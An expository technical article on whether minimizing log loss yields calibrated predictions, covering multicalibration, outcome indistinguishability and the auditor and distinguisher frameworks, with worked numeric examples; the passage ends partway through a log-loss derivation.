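# Multicalibration, outcome indistinguishability and what minimizing log loss guarantees

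## Log loss, calibration and the argument that connects them

Many machine-learning models output a probability for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether the next word of a sentence is "mind". Developers usually fit these models by minimizing log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what happened. Pretraining, the first stage of training a large language model, works this way. Practitioners often expect the resulting model to be *calibrated*, which means, for example, that about 70% of the events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen.

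Whether minimizing log loss produces calibrated predictions depends on how strictly calibration is defined. Calibration over all inputs together is a weak property, because errors on one kind of input can cancel errors on another. Learning theorists therefore also study multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups of inputs at once. Both standards are defined using a few terms that draw heavily on weather forecasting.

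### Predictors and proper losses

Each case has an input x, the information the model receives, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A *predictor* is a function f that gives each input a probability f(x) that y is 1. The *ground truth*, $f^*(x)$, is the true probability that y is 1 given x. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that nobody observes $f^*$ directly and the only access to it is through the outcomes. A forecaster who gave rain a 60% chance can see whether it rained, but cannot look up whether the true probability was 60%.

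Training uses a loss function to score a predicted probability against a single outcome. *Log loss* is −log f(x) if the event happens and −log(1 − f(x)) if it does not. (Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.) *Squared loss* is $(y - f(x))^2$. A loss is *proper* if its expected value is lowest when the predictor outputs the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other output does worse.

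Take a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecast of v for heads has expected log loss

$$-0.7\log v - 0.3\log(1-v).$$

The slope of this curve is −0.7/v + 0.3/(1 − v), which is zero only at v = 0.7. Some values:

| Forecast for heads | Expected log loss | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 |

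Both expected losses are lowest at the true probability, but they rank mistakes differently. Expected squared loss is the same for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9. Expected log loss exceeds its minimum by almost twice as much at 0.9 as at 0.5 (0.154 against 0.082), and a forecast of exactly 1 would incur infinite loss if the coin came up tails. Some natural-looking losses are not proper. The absolute error |y − v| has expected value 0.7 − 0.4v, which is lowest at v = 1, so a forecaster minimizes it by claiming to be certain of heads.

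*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces log loss to Good in 1952 and squared loss to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Winkler and Murphy apparently introduced the word "proper" in 1968, according to *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005).

The result for one coin extends to a population of inputs. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that, under a strictly proper loss, the expected loss over random pairs of input and outcome is lowest exactly when the forecast at x equals the true conditional distribution at x, for all inputs outside a set of probability zero. Each input is like its own bent coin, and a predictor that can output a separate number for every coin minimizes expected loss by outputting each coin's true probability.

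### Next-token prediction

A language model takes a *context*, the text so far, and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary. The yes-or-no setting covers one token t at a time. The context is x, and y is 1 if the next token is t and 0 otherwise. The model gives t probability f(x), and $f^*(x)$ is the probability that t follows x in the source of the training text.

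In a multiple-choice question, a single token can carry the whole answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D then amount to a forecast of the answer. The ground truth $f^*$ is still a fact about text, so if most documents in the source repeat a misconception, the misconception has the high $f^*$.

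In training, the loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Write $p_x$ for the true distribution of the next token after context x and $q_x$ for the model's distribution. Then, as Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) set out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, the expected log loss splits into two parts:

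$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_x\,H(p_x) + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_x\,\|\,q_x).$$

H is the *entropy*, the expected log loss that remains even for someone who knows the true distribution. The second part is the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, from the truth to the model. For a single context it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The split takes one line of algebra: write −log q(t) as −log p(t) + log(p(t)/q(t)) and average over t. For the bent coin the entropy is 0.611, and the KL divergence is whatever a forecast costs beyond that, 0.082 for a forecast of 0.5.

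Training cannot change the entropy of the data, so lowering the expected log loss means lowering the average KL divergence. But the total loss does not show how much of it is entropy and how much is divergence. Gopalan and Hu make this point for squared loss, which also splits into two parts, the average of $(f(x) - f^*(x))^2$ and a variance that no predictor can remove. A high loss may come from truly random outcomes or from a pattern too complex for the models under consideration.

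### What calibration does and does not require

A predictor is calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs, the outcome occurs with frequency v among the inputs that receive v:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid f(x) = v\,] = v.$$

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30 percent occur in the long run. A predictor has *overall calibration* if this match between predicted probability and frequency holds on average over all inputs. It is calibrated on a group if the match holds on average over the inputs in that group.

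Calibration is useful for making decisions. Gopalan and Hu describe someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one in the rain. If the person knows the true probability of rain, the best rule is to take the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1. Applying the same rule to the forecast is still best if the forecast is only calibrated and the person has no other information.

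But a predictor can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between inputs, by giving each one the average rate of the outcome. The weather-forecasting version is the climatological forecast, which for Independence Day in Seattle might be a smoothed record of past July 4 temperatures. Gneiting and Raftery observe that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning they spread their probability widely. The language-model version is the unigram model, which gives each token its overall frequency whatever the context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use it as their example of a fully calibrated model that misses information.

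Calibration also does not determine the probability of a particular event. One calibrated forecaster may give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain while another gives it 30%. Gopalan and Hu explain that these forecasts do not contradict each other, because each figure is correct as an average over a different collection of days.

### The usual argument

The case for expecting calibration from log loss runs like this:

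1. Log loss is proper.
2. So, among all predictors, the ground truth has the lowest expected log loss.
3. The ground truth is calibrated on every group of inputs.
4. Training minimizes log loss, so a trained model is calibrated on every group of inputs.

The ground truth $f^*$ is calibrated on every group almost by definition. In any group, each member with $f^*(x) = v$ has the outcome with probability $v$, so the frequency of the outcome among those members is $v$.

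Versions of the argument are common, though few writers spell out the part about groups. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in language models, starts from the fact that log loss equals KL divergence plus a constant and concludes that pretraining "naturally promotes calibration", provided the training data are representative of the task. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues call this belief folklore and point to the same reasoning in the user guide of scikit-learn, a standard software library, which says logistic regression is well calibrated because it optimizes log loss directly.

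The argument fails at its last step. The ground truth minimizes log loss over all predictors, but training searches only a restricted class, such as the functions that a neural network of a given size and design can compute. If that class doesn't contain the ground truth, another function has the lowest loss in the class, and the first three steps don't concern that function. In some classes the minimizer isn't even calibrated overall, as Błasiok and colleagues show for logistic regression.

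*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) proves that the true next-word distribution minimizes log loss, but states that models can't reach this optimum in practice because of limits on what they can express, on optimization and on data. When data is limited, a model that makes many passes over a small dataset can have a low loss on that dataset and a much higher one on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues set this problem aside by working with the expected loss on the whole population, which they consider reasonable for language models that see each training text once. The argument also doesn't apply to later training, such as reinforcement learning, that replaces log loss with another objective.

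Minimizing log loss over a restricted class gives the member of the class closest to the truth, where "closest" means smallest average KL divergence. The average is a second reason for caution, because it weights each group of inputs by how common it is. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease-risk model that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are a small fraction of the data. If those patients are one in a thousand, their true risk is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.5, the mistake adds about 0.0002 nats to the expected log loss, and a training run could easily end without correcting it.

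### Two groups and one prediction

The failure can occur even when no group is rare. Suppose the inputs fall into two groups of equal size, A and B. The outcome occurs with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and the model outputs 0.5 for every input.

This model is perfectly calibrated overall, because it always outputs 0.5 and the outcome occurs in half of all cases. But its prediction is 0.3 too low for every input in A, where the true probability is 0.8, and 0.3 too high for every input in B, where it is 0.2. The two errors cancel in the average.

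The optimization may still have succeeded. If the class contains only constant predictors, 0.5 has the lowest log loss among them, 0.693 nats, so further training within the class cannot reduce the loss. The ground truth has a loss of 0.500 nats. The difference, 0.193 nats, is the KL divergence from the truth to the model, and it is the same in both groups.

A trigram language model, which predicts each word from the previous two, shows the same failure in text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider the sentence openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which are correctly completed by "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" in both cases, so it must give both openings the same probabilities. If the openings are equally common, the model minimizes log loss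 by giving "her" and "his" probability one half each. These probabilities are calibrated over the pair but off by one half on each opening. Kalai and colleagues prove that on this pair every trigram model completes the sentence wrongly at least half the time.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide the average KL divergence into two parts. The first is calibration error, which compares each prediction with how often the outcome occurs when that prediction is made. The second is the information about the outcome that the input contains but the prediction lacks. Overall calibration removes only the first part. The constant 0.5 has no calibration error, so its excess loss of 0.193 nats is all missing information. A predictor that outputs 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B has a lower excess loss, 0.092 nats, even though it is not calibrated, since the outcome occurs 80% of the time when it predicts 0.6. Its excess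 loss is all calibration error, because its predictions separate the two groups completely.

Pretrained language models seem to have small calibration error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to recalibrate 45 public checkpoints (saved versions of models) and lowered the log loss on held-out text by less than 0.34% in every case. This percentage somewhat understates the miscalibration, because the total loss includes the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce. But for their own small character-level models, the gain was still less than 1% of the estimated reducible loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also judge the evidence for next-token calibration in pretrained models to be strong. So the usual argument is unsound, but its conclusion about overall calibration is often close to true, and this needs explaining.

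Overall calibration doesn't guarantee correct probabilities on A and B, since a model can pass every test of it and still be off by 0.3 on both groups. When the class contains only constant predictors, the minimizer outputs 0.5 for both. If the class also included predictors that vary with the group, the minimizer would output 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss would fall by 0.193 nats. The loss function and the data are the same in both cases, so the groups on which minimizing the loss forces the probabilities to be correct depend on the class of predictors.

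## Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability defined

Requiring calibration on every possible group is too strict, because a single input is also a group and the predictor would have to equal $f^*$ everywhere. If we require it only on a short list of groups, errors can still cancel inside each group, just as they can inside the whole population. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a standard between the two, called *multicalibration*. It fixes a class of computations and requires calibration on every group whose members some computation in the class can pick out.

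### Groups that a computation can identify

Multicalibration was proposed to address discrimination by prediction algorithms. Suppose the members of some community are on average unlikely to repay a loan, and a lender's model gives each of them the community's average repayment rate. The model is calibrated on the community, but creditworthy applicants from it can't get loans. If a simple rule can identify those applicants from the application data, a multicalibrated model must also be calibrated on them.

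The rule may use only what is known when the prediction is made. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast made a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities. The forecast gives an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in the other, and it then rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. Nobody could have told the rainier city's two sunny days from the other eight in advance, though its mayor might complain that the forecast was too pessimistic about them. "Days that turned out sunny" is not a group under the definition, because membership depends on the outcome y, not the input x.

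The class of computations determines how strong the guarantee is. It might contain every combination of four attributes, every small decision tree, or every circuit (a network of logic gates) up to some size. The groups it defines may overlap and need not match any named category. They usually don't include a random subset of a large population, because describing one takes about one bit per member of the population.

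By 2003, forecasting theorists were already asking for calibration on many sets of days at once, such as the odd days, the prime-numbered days and the days that follow exactly forty days of rain. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, call this the moral equivalent of multicalibration for an endless sequence of forecasts.

### Auditors

A single inequality covers calibration, multicalibration and a third standard called multiaccuracy. An *auditor* is a function c(x, f(x)) with values between −1 and 1 that marks inputs on which the predictor may be wrong. A positive value marks a prediction as too low and a negative value marks it as too high. A predictor passes a class of auditors with tolerance γ if every auditor c in the class satisfies

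$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x, f(x))\,(y - f(x))\,]\,\bigr| \le \gamma.$$

The quantity inside the bars is large when the auditor's marks line up with the predictor's actual errors. Which standard the inequality expresses depends on what the auditors may use:

| The auditor may depend on | Standard |
|---|---|
| the prediction f(x) only | calibration |
| the input x only | multiaccuracy |
| both x and f(x) | multicalibration |

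For calibration, suppose the class contains every function of f(x) with values in [−1, 1]. Gopalan and Hu prove that the best auditor then outputs 1 at each predicted value v where the outcome is more frequent than v, and −1 where it is less frequent. This makes the expectation the average absolute gap between prediction and frequency, so the maximum equals the *expected calibration error*, the most widely used measure of miscalibration.

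For *multiaccuracy*, the simplest auditor outputs 1 on a group and 0 elsewhere, so the inequality requires the group's average prediction to be close to its average outcome. For *multicalibration*, an auditor can output 1 only where x belongs to the group and f(x) equals some value v, so the two averages must be close at each predicted value within the group.

Neither calibration nor multiaccuracy implies the other. If two groups of equal size have true rates of 0.8 and 0.2, predicting 0.5 for everyone is calibrated. But it is not multiaccurate, because an auditor that marks the first group detects an error of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, the group's share of the population times its prediction error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an example of a predictor that is accurate on average over a group but not calibrated. Everyone in the group has a true probability of 0.5, and the predictor outputs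 1 for an arbitrary half of the members and 0 for the rest. The average prediction is correct, but each prediction is off by 0.5.

Like the expected loss, the inequality averages over the whole population, so it only weakly constrains errors on rare groups. If a group makes up a fraction μ of the population, a tolerance of γ allows an average error of up to γ/μ within the group.

The original definition instead limits the error relative to the size of the group. Within each group and at each predicted value, the average error may be at most α, except on a fraction α of the group's members. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose this form because a predictor could meet a limit on each group-and-value pair's contribution to the population average by spreading its outputs over so many values that each covers almost nobody. A class of auditors that attach a sign to every predicted value at once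 also prevents this, because the scattered errors then add up. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) uses another variant, called both "strict" and "swap" multicalibration. Results proved for one version carry over to another only after a change of constants, and sometimes not at all, so a claim that a model is multicalibrated should specify the class of auditors and the form of the tolerance.

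### A predictor that is calibrated and multiaccurate but not multicalibrated

Let groups A and B each contain half of the population. In each group the predictor outputs 0.7 for half of the members and 0.3 for the rest, which makes four cells of equal size:

| Group | Prediction | True rate | True rate minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
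| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The outcome occurs at rate (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7 among all inputs with prediction 0.7, and at rate 0.3 among those with prediction 0.3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated overall. The average prediction and the average outcome are both 0.5 in each of the groups A and B, so the predictor is also perfectly multiaccurate for these two groups.

Yet every prediction is off by 0.1. The predictor is overconfident in A, where its predictions are too far from one half, and underconfident in B. An auditor that marks only members of A with prediction 0.7 finds an error of 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. An auditor that outputs the correct sign in all four cells finds the full error of 0.1. Both auditors must use the group and the prediction together.

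A language model could make this kind of error by being overconfident on one kind of text and underconfident on another. A reliability plot, which compares predictions with frequencies over all the data, would show no error, and neither would a comparison of the average prediction with the average outcome for each kind of text.

The prediction f(x) is computed from x, so an auditor given only x could in principle run the predictor and recover f(x). Dwork and colleagues use this fact. For a fixed predictor, multicalibration on a collection of groups is the same as multiaccuracy on a finer collection, in which each group is divided by predicted value. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration differ only because the class of auditors is limited. In the example, the auditors for multiaccuracy can tell A from B but cannot tell which members received a prediction of 0.7.

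### Telling real outcomes from generated ones

Dwork and colleagues arrived at the same standards by asking what an individual probability means. Each patient either survives five years or doesn't, and there is only one outcome to observe. With coarse data, a predicted 70% could mean that 70% of patients of this type survive. But when the data include a genome, every patient is a type of their own, so there is no frequency to compare the prediction with.

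Their answer is to treat the predictor as a generator of outcomes. For an input x, flip a coin that lands 1 with probability f(x) and call the result $\tilde y$. A *distinguisher* is an algorithm that receives x together with either the real outcome y or the generated outcome $\tilde y$, and outputs 0 or 1. The predictor satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* for a class of distinguishers if every distinguisher A in the class has

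$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x, y) = 1] - \Pr[A(x, \tilde y) = 1]\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the distinguisher's *advantage*. An output of 1 does not mean "pass", so the distinguisher reveals a difference whether it outputs 1 more often or less often on generated outcomes than on real ones.

The link to auditors takes a few lines. Given x, the distinguisher outputs 1 on a real outcome with probability $f^*(x)A(x,1) + (1-f^*(x))A(x,0)$. On a generated outcome, f(x) replaces $f^*(x)$. Subtracting and averaging over x gives

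$$\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^*(x)-f(x))\,(A(x,1)-A(x,0))\bigr].$$

The last factor, $A(x,1) - A(x,0)$, lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the outcome, so it is an auditor. Conversely, an auditor for a group becomes a distinguisher that outputs 1 exactly when x belongs to the group and the outcome is 1. A general auditor c becomes a distinguisher that outputs 1 with probability (1 + c)/2 if the outcome is 1 and (1 − c)/2 if it is 0. The distinguisher's advantage then equals the absolute error that the auditor finds.

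So any error that an auditor can find gives a way to tell the model's outcomes from real ones, and vice versa. In the 0.7/0.3 example, a distinguisher that outputs 1 for members of A with outcome 1 does so a quarter of the time on both real and generated data, so it can't distinguish the two. If it also receives the prediction and outputs 1 only for members of A with prediction 0.7 and outcome 1, it outputs 1 at a rate of 0.15 on real data and 0.175 on generated data.

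### Four levels of access

The distinguisher's level of access to the predictor makes a large difference. Dwork and colleagues describe four levels, using the example of a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board examines patient files in which the outcomes are either real or generated from the program's predictions.

| Level | What the board receives | Matching standard | Predictor size that suffices |
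|---|---|---|---|
| No access | patient and outcome | multiaccuracy | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Sample access | also the prediction for that patient | multicalibration | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Oracle access | predictions for any patients it asks about | none of the above | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code access | the program itself | none of the above | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

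Here s is the distinguishers' circuit size, q is the number of queries each may make, d is the number of bits in an input, and O(·) hides a constant factor. For code access, the bound allows the distinguishers' size to grow polynomially with d and the length of the program.

The matches at the first two levels follow from the identity above. Without access, $A(x,1) - A(x,0)$ depends only on x, as the definition of a multiaccuracy auditor requires. With sample access, it depends on x and f(x), which gives multicalibration. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) notes a special case: if the distinguisher receives the prediction and the outcome but not the patient, the result is plain calibration. The translation also preserves complexity, because deciding whether someone belongs to the group takes about as much computation as running the corresponding distinguisher.

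The tolerances, however, can change a great deal. Suppose a predictor has m possible outputs and the smallest group has mass μ. The theorem guarantees errors of at most α, in the relative sense of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, only when no distinguisher has an advantage above α²μ/m. For errors of 0.05, groups of at least a tenth of the population and 20 possible outputs, this limit is 0.0000125. A model can be very close to indistinguishable and still be noticeably miscalibrated on a small group at a prediction it rarely makes.

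Oracle access is more powerful than sample access only if the queries can depend on the case at hand, so that the board can look at a particular patient and then ask what the program predicts for related ones. Dwork and colleagues show that the board gains nothing essential if it instead questions the program beforehand, writes down a summary of fixed length and then loses access. This is because for each possible summary there is an ordinary sample-access distinguisher with that summary built in.

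### How large the predictor must be

At the first two levels, the required size of the predictor depends on the distinguishers and the tolerance but not on $f^*$. Some predictor moderately larger than the distinguishers passes all of their tests, however complicated the true probabilities are. Dwork and colleagues prove this by building the predictor through repeated corrections, and about 1/ε² corrections are enough. With sample access, each correction adds one distinguisher to the circuit, so the circuit's size grows in proportion to the number of corrections.

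With oracle access, the same construction produces a predictor whose size is exponential in 1/ε². A distinguisher that makes q queries needs q copies of the current predictor inside it, and the corrected predictor contains that distinguisher, so each round multiplies the size by about q.

There is evidence that no construction can avoid this growth entirely. It rests on the problem of counting k-cliques, which are sets of k points in a network that are all connected to each other. The best known methods take time that grows like the number of points raised to a power proportional to k, and many complexity theorists believe that this is unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues construct a population and a class of distinguishers that run in roughly cubic time, however large k is. If the complexity theorists are right, every predictor that passes these distinguishers at ε = 1/(100k) must take time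 that also grows like a power proportional to k.

The construction divides the inputs into a sequence of parts, and the outcomes in each part encode the answers to a clique-counting problem one step harder than in the part before. A distinguisher doesn't have time to solve the harder problem, but it can query the predictor for answers to the previous part's problem and combine them to check the harder one. So if a predictor passes on one part, the distinguisher can use its answers there to test it on the next. To pass on the last part, the predictor has to do almost as much computation as it takes to compute $f^*$.

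Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in courts, should at least be able to query the program, not just read its past predictions. The lower bound shows that no general theorem can guarantee small predictors at the oracle level unless the assumption about cliques is false. It doesn't show that ordinary prediction problems are this hard, because Dwork and colleagues designed the population to be hard. A guarantee of multicalibration therefore covers only auditors who look at one case and one prediction at a time.

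### What passing does not show

A predictor can pass every test in a large class and still be far from $f^*$. Dwork and colleagues write that one can learn "an incorrect model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection". In their example, half of all individuals are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to, but no efficient computation can guess which half someone belongs to noticeably better than chance. A predictor that assigns 0.5 to everyone is then outcome indistinguishable for all efficient distinguishers, even though it is off by 0.5 for every individual.

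Larger classes of distinguishers force f closer to $f^*$. If the class had one distinguisher for every subset of the inputs, only predictors close to $f^*$ could pass, even if the distinguishers had no access to the predictions. But most subsets have no short description, so such a class contains computations that nobody could carry out.

In a stronger test, which Dwork and colleagues call *prediction indistinguishability*, the distinguisher receives x, the real outcome y and a number p, which is either $f^*(x)$ or f(x). They show that this requirement is too strong, using a distinguisher that outputs 0 with probability |y − p| and 1 otherwise. If the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, this distinguisher always outputs 1 when p is $f^*(x)$. When p is f(x), it outputs 0 with probability equal to the average distance between f and $f^*$. A predictor then passes the test only if it is close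 to $f^*$, which limited data and computation may make impossible. Nobody could run the test anyway, because $f^*(x)$ is never observed.

The guarantee also depends on what x contains. Dwork and colleagues note that a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but is little help in predicting who will repay a loan. A predictor that uses only genomes might pass every test that also uses only genomes, but fail one that uses bank records as well. A language model's input is the context, so failing to account for a fact about the author that the context doesn't reveal can't count as an error.

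### The regularity theorem of 2009

Much of this mathematics is older than its use in machine learning. The word "distinguisher" comes from the study of *pseudorandomness*, which concerns objects that are not random but that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. The usual aim there is to replace true randomness with something deterministic and easy to compute. Outcome indistinguishability does the reverse, using a simple random model in place of the real law of outcomes, which may be deterministic and complicated.

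In 2009 Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a theorem of this kind, known as the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, state it as follows. Take any function g from a finite set of inputs to [0, 1], any distribution over the inputs, any class of test functions and any ε > 0. Then there is a function h such that

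$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,(g(x) - h(x))\,]\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in the class},$$

and a small circuit computes h by calling functions from the class $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ times. The number of calls does not depend on how complicated g is.

With g as the ground truth and h as the predictor, this inequality defines multiaccuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore credit the 2009 paper with the algorithm for the multiaccurate case. They added the requirement that the inequality hold at each predicted value, which creates a problem because the sets being tested change whenever the predictor changes.

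Casacuberta and colleagues restate multicalibration as a way of dividing the inputs into about 1/ε parts, one for each predicted value. Within each part that isn't too small, no test in the class can distinguish g from a constant, so to these tests the outcomes look like flips of the same biased coin. Multiaccuracy doesn't guarantee this, because its errors can cancel across different predicted values.

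They use this to strengthen the classical hardcore lemma. Suppose every small circuit gets a yes-or-no function wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs. Then, by the lemma, there is a set of inputs on which small circuits can't predict the function much better than they could predict a fair coin flip. Since guessing a coin flip fails half the time, this set could cover as much as 2δ of the inputs. The 2009 theorem yields a set of size δ, while the multicalibrated version yields the full 2δ. The multicalibrated version also yields such sets within each part separately, without assuming that the function is hard.

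A parallel in graph theory gives some idea of how far apart the standards are. Szemerédi's regularity lemma divides any large dense network into parts so that the connections between them look random. Frieze and Kannan later proved a weaker version that needs far fewer parts. According to *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), multiaccuracy corresponds to the weaker version and strict multicalibration to Szemerédi's, while ordinary multicalibration suggests a new notion in between.

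In the 2009 theorem, the function h may be more complex than any of the tests it passes, and this matters for neural networks. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* instead needs "supersimulators", which pass tests more complex than themselves.

### Measuring the distance from multicalibration

Real models are never perfectly multicalibrated, so a practical definition needs a measure of how far off they are. Measuring the error is awkward even for calibration alone. For the earlier groups with true rates 0.8 and 0.2, a constant prediction of 0.5 has an expected calibration error of zero. Changing the predictions to 0.501 for the first group and 0.499 for the second raises the error to 0.299, because the outcome now occurs 80% of the time at one prediction and 20% at the other. Gopalan and Hu list robustness to such tiny changes among the properties a good measure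 should have, and expected calibration error lacks it.

A more stable measure is the *distance to calibration*, the average amount by which the predictions would have to change to match the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. It is at most 0.001 in the example. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) notes that this distance is hard to calculate because the perfectly calibrated predictors do not form a convex set that an optimizer could search easily. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) cites a proof that no method can estimate it from predictions and outcomes alone to better than a quadratic factor, so a true distance of 0.01 might be indistinguishable from one of roughly 0.1. *Smooth calibration error*, which allows only auditors that vary gradually with f(x), estimates the distance about as well as this limit permits.

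A small group can show a large gap between prediction and frequency by chance, so taking the worst gap over many groups tends to select the noisiest one. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a single number that accounts for this noise. For each group they start from the Kuiper statistic, which sorts the cases by prediction, keeps a running total of outcome minus prediction, and takes the difference between the highest and lowest points of that total. This difference equals the largest total error over any interval of predictions, so the predictions don't need to be divided into bins. They then weight each group by its signal-to-noise ratio, and report that the measure becomes noisy without these weights.

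In the 0.7/0.3 example, with totals divided by the number of cases, the statistic is zero for the whole population. In group A, the running total rises to 0.05 over the cases with prediction 0.3 and returns to zero over those with prediction 0.7, so the statistic is 0.05. In group B, the total falls to −0.05 and returns to zero, so the statistic is also 0.05. The calculation detects the error only because someone supplied A and B as groups. On real data, a model with a low score on a chosen list of groups may still be wrong on inputs that some other simple rule would pick out, and looking for such a rule is itself a learning problem.

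## How a detectable error becomes a lower loss

An auditor that detects an error in a predictor also supplies a correction. Its mark is positive where the prediction should go up and negative where it should go down, so adding a small multiple of the auditor to the predictor lowers the expected loss. The guaranteed decrease depends only on the size of the detected error, not on how complicated the ground truth is. The standard algorithms for multicalibration repeat this step. The same step also gives a condition under which ordinary training, which never searches for auditors, produces calibrated predictions.

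### The lemma for squared loss

Take a predictor f and an auditor c with values in [−1, 1], and write

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}[\,c(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))\,]$$

for the error that the auditor detects. Multicalibration with tolerance γ requires |β| ≤ γ for every auditor in the class. Now patch the predictor:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{clip}\bigl(f(x) + \beta\, c(x,f(x))\bigr),$$

where clip replaces any number below 0 by 0 and any number above 1 by 1. Let L(f) be the expected squared loss of f. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, state the lemma as

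$$L(h) \le L(f) - \beta^2.$$

To prove it, start with f + βc before clipping and multiply out the square:

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-f-\beta c)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2] - 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[c\,(y-f)] + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2].$$

The first term on the right is L(f). The expectation in the second term is β, so that term equals −2β². Since c lies between −1 and 1, c² is at most 1 and the third term is at most β². The total is therefore at most L(f) − β². Clipping cannot raise the loss, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and moving a number from outside [0, 1] to the nearer end brings it closer to the outcome.

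The same update works for either sign of β. If β is negative, the predictions are too high where c is positive, and adding βc lowers them there.

The bound is exact for the predictor that outputs 0.7 and 0.3 in each of the groups A and B. For the auditor with the correct sign in all four cells, β = 0.1, and adding 0.1 times this auditor to the predictor makes every prediction equal the true rate. This lowers the squared loss by exactly β², from 0.21 to 0.20.

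### Errors on a small group

For an auditor that marks only a small part of the population, the lemma's guarantee is far too cautious. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the data, the model predicts 0.7 for all its members, and the true rate is 0.6. The auditor that outputs 1 on the group and 0 elsewhere finds

$$\beta = 0.1 \times (0.6 - 0.7) = -0.01.$$

The lemma guarantees a fall in squared loss of β² = 0.0001. But its patch moves the group's prediction only from 0.7 to 0.69, a tenth of the correction needed. Moving the prediction to 0.6 lowers the squared loss within the group by 0.1² = 0.01. Since the group is a tenth of the data, the overall loss falls by 0.001.

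The general formula comes from letting the patch have any step size s, so that the new predictor is f + sc. The same expansion shows that the loss changes by −2sβ + s²E[c²]. This is lowest at s = β/E[c²], where the fall is β²/E[c²]. For a group of probability p whose average error is δ, meaning that the outcome rate minus the average prediction is δ, the auditor has β = pδ and E[c²] = p. The best step is then δ, and the fall is

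$$\frac{(p\delta)^2}{p} = p\,\delta^2.$$

The group's members can have different predictions, since shifting them all by δ gives the same reduction in loss. Halving the error divides the possible reduction by four, while halving the group's share of the data only halves it.

### The log-loss version

For log loss it is easier to patch the *logit*, t = ln(v/(1 − v)), which ranges over all real numbers as the probability v ranges from 0 to 1. A network trained on yes-or-no outcomes usually computes t first and then converts it to the probability v = 1/(1 + e^−t). In terms of t, the log loss is

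$$\ln(1+e^t) - y\,t.$$

Its slope is v − y, the prediction minus the outcome, so a small increase in t lowers the loss at the rate y − v. The slope itself changes at the rate v(1 − v), which is never more than 1/4. If a patch adds s·c to the logit, these two facts bound the change in the expected loss by

$$-s\beta + \tfrac{1}{8}s^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2] \;\le\; -s\beta + \tfrac{1}{8}s^2.$$

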